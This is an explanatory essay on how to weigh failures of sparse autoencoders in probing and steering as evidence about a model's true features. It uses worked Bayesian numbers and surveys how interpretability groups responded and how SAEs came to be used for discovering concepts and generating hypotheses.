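| Small loss | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Large loss | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.125 |

On these numbers, a narrow loss raises the probability of the claim, and a large loss cuts it by more than half. Someone whose view is closer to Marks's might think that true features would lose badly, say, 55% of the time instead of 20%, which is almost as often as wrong ones. A large loss would then lower the probability only to 0.28. Two people who agree about every score can still differ this much if they disagree about how a perfect dictionary would have performed.

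Smith and colleagues' probes on SAE reconstructions transferred poorly. However one settles the disagreement about the sparse probes, this result shows that those SAEs were not the complete decompositions Marks imagines, though they might still have contained many of the model's variables.

The same loss is much stronger evidence against a claim about utility, such as the claim that SAE probes usually beat dense probes on tasks like this one. A loss might have a probability of 0.2 if that claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. A loss would then lower the probability of the claim from 0.3 to 0.08. A group can therefore reasonably stop working on SAEs after results that barely change what it should believe about the model's variables.

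### Why many losses can count like one

If each loss were independent evidence, small changes would add up. Five losses, each with probability 0.7 if the features are the model's true variables and 0.95 if they are not, would lower the probability that they are from 0.3 to 0.09. Losses on 113 datasets would lower it to less than one in $10^{15}$, an absurd result that comes from assuming independence.

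Tests can share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that something common to all of them, such as a badly chosen layer, makes any dictionary lose every time. Otherwise, true features lose each test 25% of the time and wrong ones 87.5%. The chance of losing a single test is still 0.7 for true features ($0.6 + 0.4\times 0.25$) and 0.95 for wrong ones. But for five losses in a row, the probabilities are

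$$0.6 + 0.4\times 0.25^5 \approx 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 + 0.4\times 0.875^5 \approx 0.81,$$

which leave the claim at 0.24, exactly where one loss left it to two decimals. What the run of losses does raise is the probability that the tests have a common flaw, from 0.6 to 0.81.

The two main probing studies both used versions of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs from Gemma Scope and activations from layer 20, and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. If the Gemma Scope SAEs happened to be poor at that layer, both studies' results would have suffered. AxBench also took its latents from Gemma Scope, though it tested steering and used other layers as well. The 113 datasets were all tested with the same model, SAEs and rule for choosing latents, and many are variations on one kind of question.

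Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which is stronger evidence than another 20 datasets on Gemma would have been because both the model and the source of the SAEs changed. They used the same tasks and probing method, so the repetition can't rule out a flaw in those.

Nanda's appeal to many failures is stronger for the same reason. A label that depends on too many variables could spoil a probing experiment, but it is a poor explanation for weak steering. Defects such as absorption are a different kind of evidence, since researchers can observe them without assuming how a true dictionary would perform on a task. But the failures are not fully independent. If an SAE has merged two of the model's variables, that one fault in the dictionary could harm probing, steering and unlearning together. The failures would still count against the dictionary's faithfulness,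 but as fewer pieces of evidence than they seem.

### What the research groups did

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They called their own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", but were persuaded by the combination of these results with other groups' failures and the shortage of successes. They argued that no single negative result was a strong reason to change course, but that compelling cases should not be so hard to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

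They suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and planned to compare the internals of different models and to study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive and models that reason before they answer. They kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring mysterious failures, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the core problems. They advised others to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding what limits SAEs. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with less compute. Someone who has given up on finding canonical units can accept a somewhat worse SAE if it takes much less compute to train.

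Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a second public collection of SAEs, for its Gemma 3 models. The team had never called SAEs useless, so the release doesn't mean it had changed its mind. Its December 2025 essay on pragmatic interpretability went further in the same direction as the March post, proposing to judge methods by measurable progress on concrete problems instead of aiming for a complete account of how a model works.

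*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up to the 113-dataset study, takes a similar position. It considers it reasonable to keep pursuing a more ambitious form of SAE, as long as nobody confuses this with believing that current ones are great. It also favors training SAEs directly for good downstream performance. That might well make SAEs more useful, but it would weaken task scores as evidence about the model, because wrong features would win more often if they had been trained to win (last row of the first table).

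### SAEs as a way of discovering concepts

Another participant in the discussion with Marks, apparently from the DeepMind team, had come to see SAEs as an unsupervised method like clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. On this view, they are good for a first look at a model or dataset but sometimes leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places. Once someone has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably test it better. The participant did not expect SAEs to find the "true representational directions".

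Marks largely agreed, and said he had always treated SAEs as something like clustering, with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. He accepted that people who had hoped for "enumerative safety", which requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes, should probably update a lot. The size of the update depends on where someone starts. With the second table's probabilities for a large loss, someone who began at 0.8 falls to 0.57, while someone who began at 0.05 falls to 0.02 and may not notice a change.

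In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (June 2025), Peng and colleagues turn this view into advice. They recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones, with uses that include auditing models and research in the social and health sciences. A version of the proposal later appeared as a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

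HypotheSAEs, the method in Movva, Peng and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, is an example of this use. It starts with texts and a quantity to explain, such as headlines and their click counts. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects the latents that predict the quantity, and uses a language model to describe each one. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" is then a hypothesis about why people click.

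The selection step is close to sparse probing, but the final result is the hypothesis, not the classifier's score. Researchers can test the hypothesis on new headlines without looking inside the model again, so its success is only weak evidence that the features are the model's true variables. If true features led to good hypotheses 70% of the time, and wrong but readable ones did so 60% of the time, a success would raise the probability that the features are true from 0.3 to 0.33.

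Some of the sceptics have moved towards this use. Lewis Smith and Nanda contributed to a toolkit for analysing large collections of text, which *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents as an alternative to costly analysis by language models and to dense embeddings. Its intended uses include finding biases in training data and undesirable behaviour in models. Korznikov and colleagues instead built on the doubts in 2026, citing the failures in probing and steering when they introduced their frozen baselines.

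SAEs should also be compared with strong baselines when they are used for discovery. The participant who compared SAEs to clustering was unsure whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor compute-intensive training beforehand. Such methods had often been good enough when the team tried to explain puzzling model behaviour, though the participant thought this might change.
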